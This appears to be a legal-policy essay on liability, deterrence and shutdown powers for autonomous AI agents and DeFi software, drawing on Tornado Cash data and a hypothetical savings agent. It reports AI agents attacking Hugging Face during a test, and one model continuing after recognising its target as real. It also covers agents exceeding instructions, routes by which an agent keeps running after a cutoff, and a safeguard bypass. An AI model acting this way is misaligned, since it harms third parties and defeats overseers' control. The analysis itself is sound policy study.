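The table is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Seven of its thirteen rows record settlements, guilty pleas, a default judgment or early rulings on a plaintiff's allegations, so no court tested the evidence in those cases. Only Storm and Pertsev went to trial over software they helped build, and both are still fighting their convictions. Storm's two undecided charges carry up to 40 years in prison, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

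Authorities also tend to sue people they can find. Holding keys, running a website and collecting fees all leave traces, so the pattern may partly reflect who was easy to identify. It is weak evidence of how authorities would treat a developer who publishes an immutable program anonymously and never touches it again.

### Where the comparison with smart contracts breaks down

The Dutch court held Pertsev responsible partly because Tornado Cash did what its founders had built it to do. That reasoning fits a fixed program, whose behaviour a competent reader of the code can work out in advance. It fits an AI agent less well, because the agent's operator can often truthfully say that nobody wrote or chose the harmful step.

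*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, describes a trade-off in which each generation of automation can do more than the last but is harder to verify. Engineers can prove mathematically that a rule-based trading bot follows its specification, but they cannot yet do this for a language model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output), and the leading models are far larger.

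The difference matters most for crimes that require knowledge or intent. Prosecutors could show that Storm knew about stolen ether and kept the business going, but an agent's operator may learn what it did only afterwards. During a test, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company and then carried on. That record would be damning if a human hacker had written it, but the law has no settled way to attribute knowledge to a company based on the written reasoning of a model it runs. A court could more easily ask whether the company should have read the record in time to intervene.

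The judge in Eisenberg's case found no lie, because Eisenberg had only pressed buttons. An agent that persuades people to hand over their savings does so in words, so a false statement would be easy to find. Prosecutors would then have to show that some person meant to deceive, and the fraud case could depend on that.

The gap between agents and fixed programs is narrower for negligence, because people often misread fixed programs too, as the developers of Cetus and Oasis did. Agents also sometimes show warning signs of what they will do, as OpenAI's did before the break-in at Hugging Face.

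### An agent that loses a customer's savings

Suppose Dana, a programmer in California, builds an agent called Finch on top of a commercial AI model. Finch takes in customers' savings and moves them between lending programs to earn interest. Dana and four friends put $20,000 into a wallet for Finch's running costs and agree to share the profits. Only Finch can sign transactions from the wallet. Dana tells Finch to use well-established programs.

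Omar entrusts Finch with $90,000. Finch finds a new program that pays double the usual rate, records in its log that it cannot verify who runs the program, and sends Omar's money there anyway. The program is a fraud, and the money is lost. Finch's own wallet has $15,000 left, so Omar needs somebody else to pay the other $75,000.

Omar would probably begin with his contract. Agency law makes a person, the principal, answer for what an agent does on their behalf, but a legal agent must also be a person. The American Law Institute's restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. On that view, Dana made the agreement with Omar through Finch, much as a shop makes agreements through its website. If Finch promised to use only established programs, Dana broke the promise, however carefully she had built Finch.

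Courts have begun to apply similar reasoning to AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Treating Finch as an instrument could be harsher on Dana than treating it as an employee, because an employer can sometimes escape liability when an employee abandons the job for a private purpose, and the law does not recognize private purposes in a tool.

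If Finch had promised nothing, Omar could sue Dana for negligence. He would have to show that she owed him a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused a foreseeable loss. The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability, gives the example of a company that skips recommended tests of its navigation software. A car using the software speeds up at an unmarked road closure and hits a pedestrian, who can sue over the skipped tests. Omar's lawyers would look for precautions that Dana skipped, such as a limit on how much money Finch could put into one program.

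Courts are often reluctant to award damages for negligence when the victim has lost only money. Omar has a better chance than most because he handed his savings to a service that undertook to look after them. A stranger who lost money because Finch's trades moved a price would have a much smaller chance.

Dana might argue that she could not have foreseen Finch's decision. Blycha and colleagues answer that the legal test is whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about, and that published incidents have already shown agents exceeding their instructions. Their argument is convincing in Finch's case, since putting money somewhere risky is an obvious way for a savings agent to fail. It would be less convincing if Finch had hacked a bank to recover the money.

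A California court may soon have to consider how much care AI developers owe the public. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and made misleading statements about safety. Like most of the blockchain cases, the suit is about the conduct of people involved with the software.

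### The defence that California abolished

Dana may not argue that Finch acted by itself. Under California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI cannot argue in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously (California Legislature, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The bill's sponsor pointed to chatbots that had coaxed children into self-harm, according to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblymember Krell, 2025), but the wording also covers agents like Finch.

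The Assembly's analysis calls the law "largely preemptive" because no defendant had yet tested this defence in court. TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, objected that the bill risked making companies liable for any harm associated with AI, even if they had been careful. The final text addresses most of that objection by still allowing defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

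Those exceptions also restore much of the abolished defence. Dana cannot argue that Finch made its own decision, but she can use largely the same facts to argue that no reasonable programmer would have expected that decision. AB 316 probably matters most against defendants whose only defence is that the machine acted on its own.

### Liability without fault

Under product liability, Omar would not have to prove that anybody was careless, only that Finch was defective and that the defect caused his loss. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly includes software. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, though only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing it into national law by late summer, according to Reed Smith's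 *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

The directive would not help Omar even if he lived in one of those countries. It covers death and injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim does not use professionally. According to the recitals (explanatory notes) in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an earlier print of the same law, purely economic loss alone should not trigger liability. Omar would have a claim if Finch had wiped his family photographs. Hugging Face and PocketOS could not have used the directive either, because only natural persons can claim compensation under it.

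Victims who do qualify get help proving their case. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume one once the victim has shown that it is likely. The maker can rebut that presumption, or escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of AI models may well use this second defence, since they often cannot tell what a new model will do. Finland will continue to exclude it.

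Makers can usually also avoid liability for a defect that arose after release, unless it comes from software they still control. The directive counts the ability to supply updates as control, so a developer who gives up that ability may be in a better legal position, much as the Tornado Cash developers' loss of control protected their pools from sanctions. Giving it up would not help if the dangerous behaviour was already present in the model at release.

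In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for victims who must prove fault. It would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harm unless the defendant showed otherwise, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal and published the formal withdrawal on 6 October, as EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports. Europeans in Omar's position must rely on their own country's rules on contracts and negligence.

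Strict liability would go further than product liability, because Omar would not have to show that Finch was defective. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, which remain risky however much care people take. A savings agent hardly belongs in that category. A company that removes the safeguards from a model skilled at hacking and sets it to work is a better candidate, because the danger comes from the activity itself. In 2020 the European Parliament called for operators of high-risk AI systems to be strictly liable, but the Commission's milder 2022 proposal was not adopted either.

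Omar could also sue Dana's four friends as her partners, and each of them might owe him the whole sum. If the friends helped to decide what Finch should do, they would resemble the firms that Judge Chhabria kept as defendants in the Lido case. If they only put in money, a judge who followed his approach might dismiss the claims against them, but a judge who applied the looser test in *Sarcuni* might not. Friends who had lent Dana money at a fixed rate of interest would be creditors, not partners. Dana could have protected her friends from this liability by setting up a company, although she would still be liable for her own negligence.

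### When the operator has vanished

Now suppose that Dana never used her real name, paid for Finch's server in cryptocurrency and has disappeared. Omar's claims against her are as strong as before, but he can't find her to serve her with papers. A judge might let him serve her through the chat window on Finch's website, as Judge Orrick did with Ooki DAO, but Finch might be the only one to read the papers there.

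Omar might still get the $15,000. The wallet's contents are property even though Finch is not a person, and they probably belong to Dana or to the partnership. If the money is in a stablecoin, the issuer can freeze it. To recover the rest, he has to look at who else was involved.

The company that supplied the AI model is the easiest to find. AB 316 bars it from blaming the model's autonomy, but Omar would still have to show that the company was careless or that the model was defective. The company would point out that Dana chose the task, wrote the instructions and set no limits. Omar's claim would be stronger if the company had kept serving Finch after receiving complaints about it, because continuing after a warning hurt the defendants in several of the blockchain cases.

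The EU directive deals with absent manufacturers more directly than the other routes. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative and, if there is neither, a business that stored or shipped the product. If nobody can identify any such business in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month. Some online marketplaces have the same duty. The directive also allows governments to compensate victims when no liable person exists or the liable person can't pay.

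This chain works only if someone in it acts commercially. The directive exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes a free model and then disappears leaves no one else to sue under it. But a company that builds the model into its own product becomes liable for it.

Partnership law becomes more useful to Omar once Dana is gone, because any one of the friends might owe the full $75,000. The public record shows their payments into Finch's wallet but not their names. Strict liability adds little, since Omar would not have to prove fault but would still need a defendant.

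### Keeping liability on people, or letting an agent owe money

Like FTC Chairman Ferguson, many lawmakers want liability to stay with people and companies. Since 2022, legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills that deny AI systems legal personhood or declare that they cannot be conscious, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed such bills. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

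The laws differ in how much they rule out. Utah's law forbids government bodies to recognise AI as a legal person (Utah Legislature, 2024). It defines personhood to include the rights and duties of persons other than individuals, so it excludes even a status like a company's. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged the law in court. Tennessee's law excludes AI from the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). A company is not a natural person either, so Tennessee may have left a status like a company's open to AI.

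A ban on personhood stops Dana from telling Omar to sue Finch, but it does not give Omar anyone to sue once Dana has vanished. The forum post adds that a ban does little even when the people are known, because existing law can already hold several parties responsible for one harm.

Some scholars would instead give agents a limited legal personality like a company's. Finch could then own its wallet and make contracts, and Omar could sue it by name. But Dana could regularly withdraw the profits, leaving Finch too poor to pay for its mistakes. Xu (2026) wants agents to become economic equals of humans, but concedes in *The Agent Economy* that nobody can imprison or fine one "in any meaningful way". Companies can be short of money too, but they have directors whom a court can punish. Another risk, mentioned in the forum post, is that agents with property rights could accumulate resources and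 power.

Company law may already allow something close to this. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a founder could set up a limited liability company, write into its operating agreement that the company must follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its only member. The company would still be a legal person, but software would control it. Many American statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for some time, so Bayern also considered arrangements in which two such companies own each other. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept any of this.

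Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, found the possibility alarming. Companies run by algorithms could attract criminals, because nobody inside them would fear prison. A ban in one place might achieve little, since states and countries compete for the fees new companies pay, and a founder could register elsewhere. Utah's law might not stop such companies either, because the legal person would be the company, not the AI.

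Omar would be slightly better off with such a company than with Dana, who has vanished. The company would have a name and normally someone appointed to receive legal papers, but it would still have only $15,000.

### Insurance, collateral and registration

A law could require anybody who lets an agent handle other people's savings to have insurance, as most drivers must. Omar could then collect from the insurer even if Dana had disappeared. But insurers set prices based on past losses, and agents have a short history that each new model makes less relevant. Thousands of agents may also run on the same model, so one flaw could cause many losses at once. Car accidents are much easier to insure because they mostly happen independently.

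Collateral avoids the pricing problem. Finch could lock $50,000 in a smart contract that pays out when a court or arbitrator rules against Finch. The amount is hard to choose, because $50,000 would not cover Omar's loss and a deposit large enough to cover it would exclude most small operators. Somebody also has to enter the ruling into the smart contract, and that person could make mistakes or take bribes.

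Xu notes that agents start without assets and suggests that they pledge their reputation instead, as a score that falls when they default. The score could help customers choose between agents, but lowering it does not repay Omar. An agent with a ruined score could also start again under a new identity, since, according to Xu, anyone can create one by generating a pair of keys.

Registering agents is meant to ensure that there is always somebody to sue. Blycha and colleagues propose a register that links each agent to one or more identified legal persons, with software that checks the agent's actions against the authority those persons have given it. They argue that strict liability without a system like this would discourage people from using agents, because operators could not manage or insure the risk.

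The people who most need to register are the least likely to do it. Crypto regulators already have this problem, and hardly any have managed to register a DeFi arrangement. A registered owner might also be a front with no money, so registration would work better combined with insurance.

Blycha and colleagues want organisations to deal only with registered agents, which would put pressure on operators to register. This is more promising where an agent needs a business that already knows its customers, such as a cloud host, an AI company or an exchange. An open blockchain has no such business controlling access. If Dana ran Finch on her own computer with a freely available model and took deposits only in cryptocurrency, nobody would have to check whether Finch was registered before Omar sent the money.

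## Whether penalties deter autonomous software or the people around it

Legislators also use penalties to deter people from causing losses. The sanctions on Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, are the best test so far, because researchers can count every deposit and withdrawal on a public record. Use of the mixer fell by about three-quarters and was still low three months after the Treasury lifted the sanctions. But the code ran as before, and many thieves kept using it.

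### When a penalty outweighs the gain

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in the 1960s. People break a rule if they expect to gain more than they expect to lose. If g is the gain, p the chance of punishment and F the size of the penalty, the penalty deters when

p × F > g.

A fine cannot take more than the defendant has. If A is the money an authority can actually reach, the condition becomes

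p × min(F, A) > g,

where min(F, A) is the smaller of the two amounts.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Ooki DAO's fine of $643,542 "sufficient as a deterrent", but did not estimate the gain or the chance of punishment. Suppose, as an illustration, that a similar DAO expects to gain $550,000, the sum that bZeroX said it had collected in fees. The fine would deter it only if it put its chance of punishment above about 85 per cent. If it put the chance at 20 per cent, the expected penalty would be about $129,000, and the fine would have to exceed $2.75 million to deter it. If the CFTC could collect only $100,000 of the DAO's money, the expected penalty at the same 20 per cent chance would be $20,000, and a larger fine would not raise it.

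For a DAO, A can be close to zero even if the treasury is full, because somebody with the keys has to release the money. Prison and orders to remove a website work regardless of what the defendant owns.

The model leaves out that people misjudge their chances of being punished and that some obey the law because they think they should. It also depends on somebody making a decision. An immutable pool makes no decisions, so the sanctions could reduce its use only by changing what people did.

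### How far use of Tornado Cash fell

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares the average week before the listing with the average week after it, using data from January 2020 to December 2023. *Evasion Under Blockchain Sanctions* (Liu, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) compares all 957 days of the sanctions with the 966 days before them. The two studies' results for Ethereum are close.

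| Measure | Before | Under sanctions | Change | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits per week | 1,184 | 307 | −74% | Brownworth and colleagues |
| Withdrawals per week | 1,093 | 341 | −69% | Brownworth and colleagues |
| Addresses that made deposits | 39,397 | 9,175 | −77% | Liu and colleagues |
| Ether deposited | 3.49 million | 1.01 million | −71% | Liu and colleagues |

Other studies report steeper falls. Cristodaro and colleagues found a drop of more than 90 per cent within a month on Ethereum and two other blockchains. Wu and Bear (2026), in *Crypto privacy after sanctions*, reported a 97 per cent fall in daily transactions for the main version of the mixer. The choice of starting point may explain much of the difference. Cristodaro and colleagues give an earlier average of more than 3,800 deposits a week on Ethereum, but their table lists about 202,000 Ethereum deposits over more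 than five years. At 3,800 a week, the mixer would have reached that total in about a year, so the figure looks more like a peak than an average.

The studies also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools, which matters because a fuller pool hides its users better. Brownworth and colleagues found that most pools refilled after an initial rush to withdraw, and Wu and Bear report that balances grew. Cristodaro and colleagues say that the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking. But the deposits and withdrawals in their table leave about 148,000 ether in the pools in June 2025. Liu and colleagues' figures imply about 221,000 ether at the listing and 144,000 at the delisting. The pools therefore seem to have lost about a third of their ether between the listing and the delisting.

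The delisting in March 2025 made little immediate difference. Cristodaro and colleagues mention a partial recovery in their summary, but their weekly counts show no rebound by 19 June 2025, when their data end.

The fall had other causes besides fear of punishment. The mixer's website disappeared within days of the listing, so some people may have stopped because they no longer knew how to use it. Cristodaro and colleagues point out that they had no similar unsanctioned mixer to compare it with. Wu and Bear found that average daily transactions across all privacy programs on Ethereum's main network fell by 48 per cent, which suggests that many users did not switch to another mixer there. However, nearly half of all mixing had moved to cheaper networks connected to Ethereum by 2025, so the 48 per cent figure overstates the overall decline.

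The weak response to the delisting also suggests that something besides the legal penalty kept people away. Each user who leaves a mixer makes it less useful to the rest, so a temporary penalty can do lasting damage. A program that doesn't depend on having many users might have recovered faster. Storm was also still awaiting trial, which may have kept some users away.

### Who stopped and who carried on

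Ordinary users probably changed their behaviour most. According to Wu and Bear, the share of depositors who had received their money from an exchange that holds customers' funds fell from about 14 per cent before the sanctions to under 3 per cent afterwards. These exchanges usually know their customers' names, so these depositors had more reason to expect trouble. Some exchanges also blocked transactions with the mixer, which may have discouraged depositors directly.

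Many users seem to have moved to Railgun, a program that has checked deposits against lists of suspicious addresses since 2023. Its share of mixing on Ethereum's main network rose from 13 per cent in 2022 to 71 per cent in 2025. This helped the Treasury because thieves found it harder to hide among other users, who kept some privacy. But users now depend on private companies to keep the lists accurate. The sanctions also did serious harm to lawful users. Wu and Bear cite an estimate that about 70 per cent of the money in Tornado Cash before the listing was not criminal.

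Criminals also responded, though less than other users. The tracing firm TRM Labs found that Tornado Cash's volume fell by about 85 per cent while the criminal share nearly doubled, according to DL News' *Dirty crypto makes up growing share of assets in Tornado Cash*. Even if the share had fully doubled, the amount of criminal money would have fallen by about 70 per cent, so the rising share is poor evidence that sanctions had no effect on criminals.

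Liu and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion. Of 60 large thefts during the sanctions in which the thieves laundered the money, they found that Tornado Cash was the main tool in 47. The three busiest days for deposits after the initial shock were all in 2024, and on each of them a single known thief supplied at least 77 per cent of the ether. Many thieves were therefore willing to use a sanctioned mixer, but without a matching count for the years before the sanctions, the study cannot rule out that the sanctions deterred others.

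The model helps explain why thieves were harder to deter. Someone who has stolen $50 million already faces a long prison sentence, so a sanctions violation adds little to F. Hackers in North Korea face almost no chance of arrest, so p is close to zero. Users of Garantex, a sanctioned Russian exchange, were in a similar position because Russia did not enforce American sanctions. Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds* reported that the tracing firm Chainalysis had concluded these users had "virtually no incentive to stop".

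**Intermediaries** on Ethereum were divided over whether to handle Tornado Cash transactions. Most validators now let specialist companies called builders choose the transactions in each block. Builders offer the finished blocks to validators through other companies called relays. Builders and relays can refuse to handle Tornado Cash transactions, and validators can choose to deal only with those that refuse.

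Many did refuse at first. About 80 per cent of blocks complied with the sanctions in November 2022, but the share later fell to 27 per cent, according to The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%*. Those figures rely partly on relays' promises to comply, and *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) reports that every relay that made this promise let some forbidden transactions through.

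Builders became more cautious after Judge Pitman upheld the sanctions in August 2023. Brownworth and colleagues found that builders responsible for 89 per cent of blocks stopped including the mixer's transactions towards the end of that month. The timing fits the model, because the ruling made punishment for ignoring the sanctions more likely. But across all builders, the share of blocks containing such transactions fell only slightly, and the statistical evidence for that fall is weak. One company, Titan Builder, had made about a tenth of all blocks since February 2023 and kept including them.

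Titan's tenth of the blocks was enough to get a user's transactions through. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so a user who depended entirely on Titan would wait about two minutes on average. On Sui, validators with just over a third of the stake could stop a thief's transactions, but Ethereum's builders can do so only if practically all of them refuse. Over the whole sanctions period, builders that consistently refused made only 19 per cent of blocks, according to Liu and colleagues. Even those builders accepted later transactions with money that had come out of the pools.

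Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a New York Fed blog post, finds that none of the ten largest validators changed its approach during the period studied. The two biggest, which handled about 40 per cent of blocks, kept accepting blocks with Tornado Cash transactions. These blocks paid 15 to 23 per cent less in fees, so the economists infer that the validators acted out of principle. The validators could also have been indifferent, since one that always takes the highest offer, regardless of who made it, will end up with some of these blocks.

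Titan does not appear to have suffered for carrying on. In August 2026 it was making 54 per cent of the blocks counted by MEV Watch, a website run by opponents of filtering sanctioned addresses. The site classed relays with about 39 per cent of deliveries as filtering, but they may no longer have excluded Tornado Cash.

### The incentive to give up control

Penalties can also change how developers build software. Suppose that keeping the administrator keys raises a developer's chance of punishment from p₀ to p₁. Giving them up has a cost, c, because nobody can then repair a mistake. The developer gains from giving up the keys if

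(p₁ − p₀) × F > c.

Larger penalties encourage developers to give up the keys that control a program if doing so makes them less likely to be punished. That would be perverse, because the program would become harder to stop.

It is uncertain how much giving up the keys to a program lowers a developer's chance of punishment. Doing so shielded Tornado Cash's pools from sanctions, but Pertsev and Storm were still convicted. Giving up the keys seems to protect the program better than it protects a developer who keeps promoting it.

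The clearest evidence of a perverse effect is bZeroX's transfer of its keys to a DAO. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said the transfer was "apparently for the express purpose of avoiding regulation", and Kistner's remarks on the public call support this. But this is one company, and the court's description comes from a default judgment. The transfer also came a year before the Tornado Cash sanctions, and Tornado Cash's founders had given up control of the pools a year before that, so the sanctions cannot have caused either decision.

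Nobody seems to have measured whether other developers gave up their keys sooner, hid their names or left the field because of the sanctions. Researchers could at least count how many gave up their keys, because smart contracts often record when an owner gives up the role. Cristodaro and colleagues report that influential developers publicly distanced themselves from Tornado Cash, but they do not say how many. Some developers instead added screening. Railgun introduced its checks while the sanctions were in force, and a newer mixer called Privacy Pools lets users prove that their money comes from screened deposits. For now, the perverse effect is a plausible risk with one well-documented example.

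### Could an AI agent be deterred?

Unlike an immutable pool, an AI agent can read about a penalty and take it into account. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face already had the right answer to their exercise, but they expected the grader to check how they had found it. They were responding to a penalty that OpenAI's version of the test did not include. The law had less influence on Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. An agent may therefore respond strongly to whatever affects its task and hardly at all to a fine or a court order.

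One view is that the law should give agents something to lose. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, have argued that AI systems with rights to own property and make contracts would have more reason to cooperate with people. Suppose Finch, the imaginary savings agent, has $15,000 of its own. A forbidden trade would earn its customers an extra $5,000, and regulators catch one such trade in five. However large the fine, Finch's expected loss is at most $3,000, so if it values its own money and its customers' equally, it makes the trade. If Finch had $50,000, its expected loss could reach $10,000, which would be enough to deter it.

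This works only if Finch tries to keep its money. A person who pays a fine has less to spend on everything else, but Finch may need money only to finish a task, and a fine that arrives afterwards wouldn't affect that task. Dana could also refill the wallet. An agent that tries to keep its money would be easier to deter, but it could also be more dangerous.

Cutting off an agent's access to a service may work better than a fine, because it can take effect while the agent is still working. But other agents learn nothing from this unless somebody tells them or uses the episode in training. Ethereum's builders could read about Pitman's ruling and change their behavior, whereas an AI agent that would have obeyed such a ruling will carry on if it never sees it.

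The other view is that only an agent's training and the people who run it matter. Cullen O'Keefe and other legal scholars argue that developers should build "law-following" agents, which refuse to break the law even when their operators tell them to. Penalties would then fall on the companies and people who could have built or supervised an agent properly. Developers can change a model's behaviour directly, so threatening it with penalties seems roundabout.

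Training is not fully reliable, however. In the ExploitGym test, some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack, but others took part. An agent also needs to know the law. In 2023, a law-following agent would probably have avoided Tornado Cash because of a sanctions listing that an appeals court later rejected. An operator who wants to break the law can also look for a model without such training. Dana, who has vanished and has little money that authorities could seize, would be almost as hard to deter as a hacker in North Korea.

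The view that penalties deter the people around the software has more support at present, because the most visible changes after the summer's incidents came from companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their work before receiving any penalty, so they may have acted out of concern for safety, fear of bad publicity or an expectation of penalties. The view that penalties deter the software itself has not been tested directly, because no authority has tried to fine an AI agent.

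Large fines on companies can also discourage them from looking for incidents, because they expect to be punished for whatever they find. Anthropic found its three incidents by searching its own records. Regulators could make companies less reluctant to search by fining them much less if they report an incident promptly than if they conceal it.

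## What powers exist to shut down an AI agent

An AI agent usually depends on several companies, each of which can make its work harder or impossible. Governments have few legal powers to order those companies to act. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty laws, technical standards and company policies on AI, only seven of which contain a binding rule about stopping an AI system or service. The United States has no general power of this kind, and the European Union's powers work mainly by taking products off the market.

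### Four orders an authority might give

If regulators learned that Finch, the imaginary savings agent, was sending customers' money to fraudulent programs, they could order somebody to **stop Finch itself**. Dana, who built it, could shut down its program. If she has vanished, the company that rents her the server could do it. This would hardly affect other businesses, but it might hurt Finch's customers. If Finch has borrowed on Lantern against a customer's ether and the price of ether falls while Finch is off, nobody will add collateral and Lantern will sell the ether. Abrupt shutdowns can be dangerous in older industries too. In 2013, firefighters in Quebec shut down a burning locomotive, which left nothing to supply the train's air brakes. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, and 47 people died.

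The regulators could instead order the AI company to **withdraw the model** that Finch runs on. Only the company can do this, and all its other customers would lose the model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of a known way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages by 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the method. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and that other public models could do similar things.

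A third possibility is to **cut off Finch's money or accounts**. Stablecoin issuers, exchanges and the online services Finch logs into could all carry out such an order. Finch might keep running but could not do much. Omar's savings may be in the same wallet, so a freeze would lock up the victim's money too.

Finally, a government could **require developers to build in a stop function** before releasing an agent. They could test it before release, when a failure would do no harm. The requirement would not help with agents already running without a stop function, and someone would still have to decide when to use it.

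### What an agent needs to keep running

| Finch needs | Who could cut it off | How Finch might continue | If the model's weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model | The AI company | Use another company's model | No company can cut it off |
| Computers | Dana's web host, a cloud company, the electricity supplier | Start again on another server | Finch needs more powerful computers, but Dana could own them |
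| Accounts | The services that issued them | Open or steal others | No change |
| Money | Stablecoin issuers, exchanges, banks | Hold ether, which has no issuer | Finch no longer has to pay an AI company |
| An operator | A court or the police, if they can find Dana | Carry on until a bill or a fault needs her attention | No change |

A smart contract needs only its blockchain and has no accounts for anyone to close. Finch is therefore much easier to interrupt than Lantern's immutable vault. But interrupting Finch at one point may leave the rest running. Perez notes that when the AI company stops the model from answering, instructions the agent has already sent may still take effect. An agent blocked by one service may try another. No single company can see whether all of Finch has stopped.

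Model weights are the numbers that determine a model's output, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. Once the weights are published, the developer and hosting sites can take down their download pages, but they cannot delete the copies that people have already made.

In 2021 the FTC ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The FTC relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them. Such an order would be hard to enforce against a model whose weights are public, because the FTC would not know whom to ask for a statement.

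An agent that runs on public weights still needs computers. The largest models require specialised processors that most people rent, so cloud companies would have some influence over an agent like Finch. They would have much less influence over an agent that needs only a small model and an ordinary machine. Restricting public weights would also hinder defenders such as Hugging Face, which relied on a freely downloadable model to analyse the July attack.

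### The law in force in Europe and Asia

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, meaning those whose uses can seriously affect people's safety or rights, to let a human overseer interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring them to a safe state. A business that uses such a system must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Public authorities may not press the stop button themselves. The EU has also amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, where companies can check when the duties on high-risk systems begin.

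Under the Act, national authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules and presents a risk. The company has at most 15 working days to comply, and if it does nothing, the authority must restrict or recall the system. Authorities can also demand changes to a high-risk system that follows every rule but is still dangerous. Perez dates this power to 2 August 2026. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system that customers already have, so authorities can use these powers against an agent that is already running. However, an agent that can empty an account in seconds could do so long before a 15-day deadline passes.

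The European Commission has a similar power over general-purpose models, such as the one Finch runs on. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may first start a "structured dialogue" with the company, according to the Commission's online text of *Article 93*. A company that refuses the Commission's "request", as the article calls it, risks a fine of 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Draft rules would also let the Commission inspect a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models under draft rules*. Better inspection would reduce the risk of a mistaken recall, but giving more people access to the weights would increase the risk that someone leaks them.

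Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can also order a suspension themselves. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to life or health, and the recipient needs a good reason to refuse. Perez doubts that the Korean power would work in a real emergency, because so many agencies hold it and none has an organisation prepared to use it. That seems right, although American agencies don't have even this power.

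### What American courts and agencies can do

The Commerce Department's June order was an export control, a tool for restricting foreign access to technology. An executive order President Trump signed a week earlier sets up voluntary testing of models before release and says it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

State laws mostly require companies to report incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, as does New York's RAISE Act from January 2027. If somebody could die, developers must tell an authority within 24 hours. Neither law lets that authority stop the model. California's AI Transparency Act comes closest to a stop power. It requires a developer to cancel a business customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's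 ability to label AI-made content, but other customers can keep using the system.

Courts have broader powers but usually act late. California sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisances, which are activities that endanger or obstruct the public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants the court to order the defendants to end the alleged practices, give up any profits from them, and each pay $2,500 for every violation of the competition law. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but publicly disclosed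 only 27.

OpenAI's spokesman responded to California's lawsuit by saying that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Even if that is true, it is a better argument for suing more companies than for dropping the case against OpenAI. If California wins, a judge could impose conditions on how OpenAI tests its models. Those conditions would be useful, but they would apply only to future tests, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face stopped running in July.

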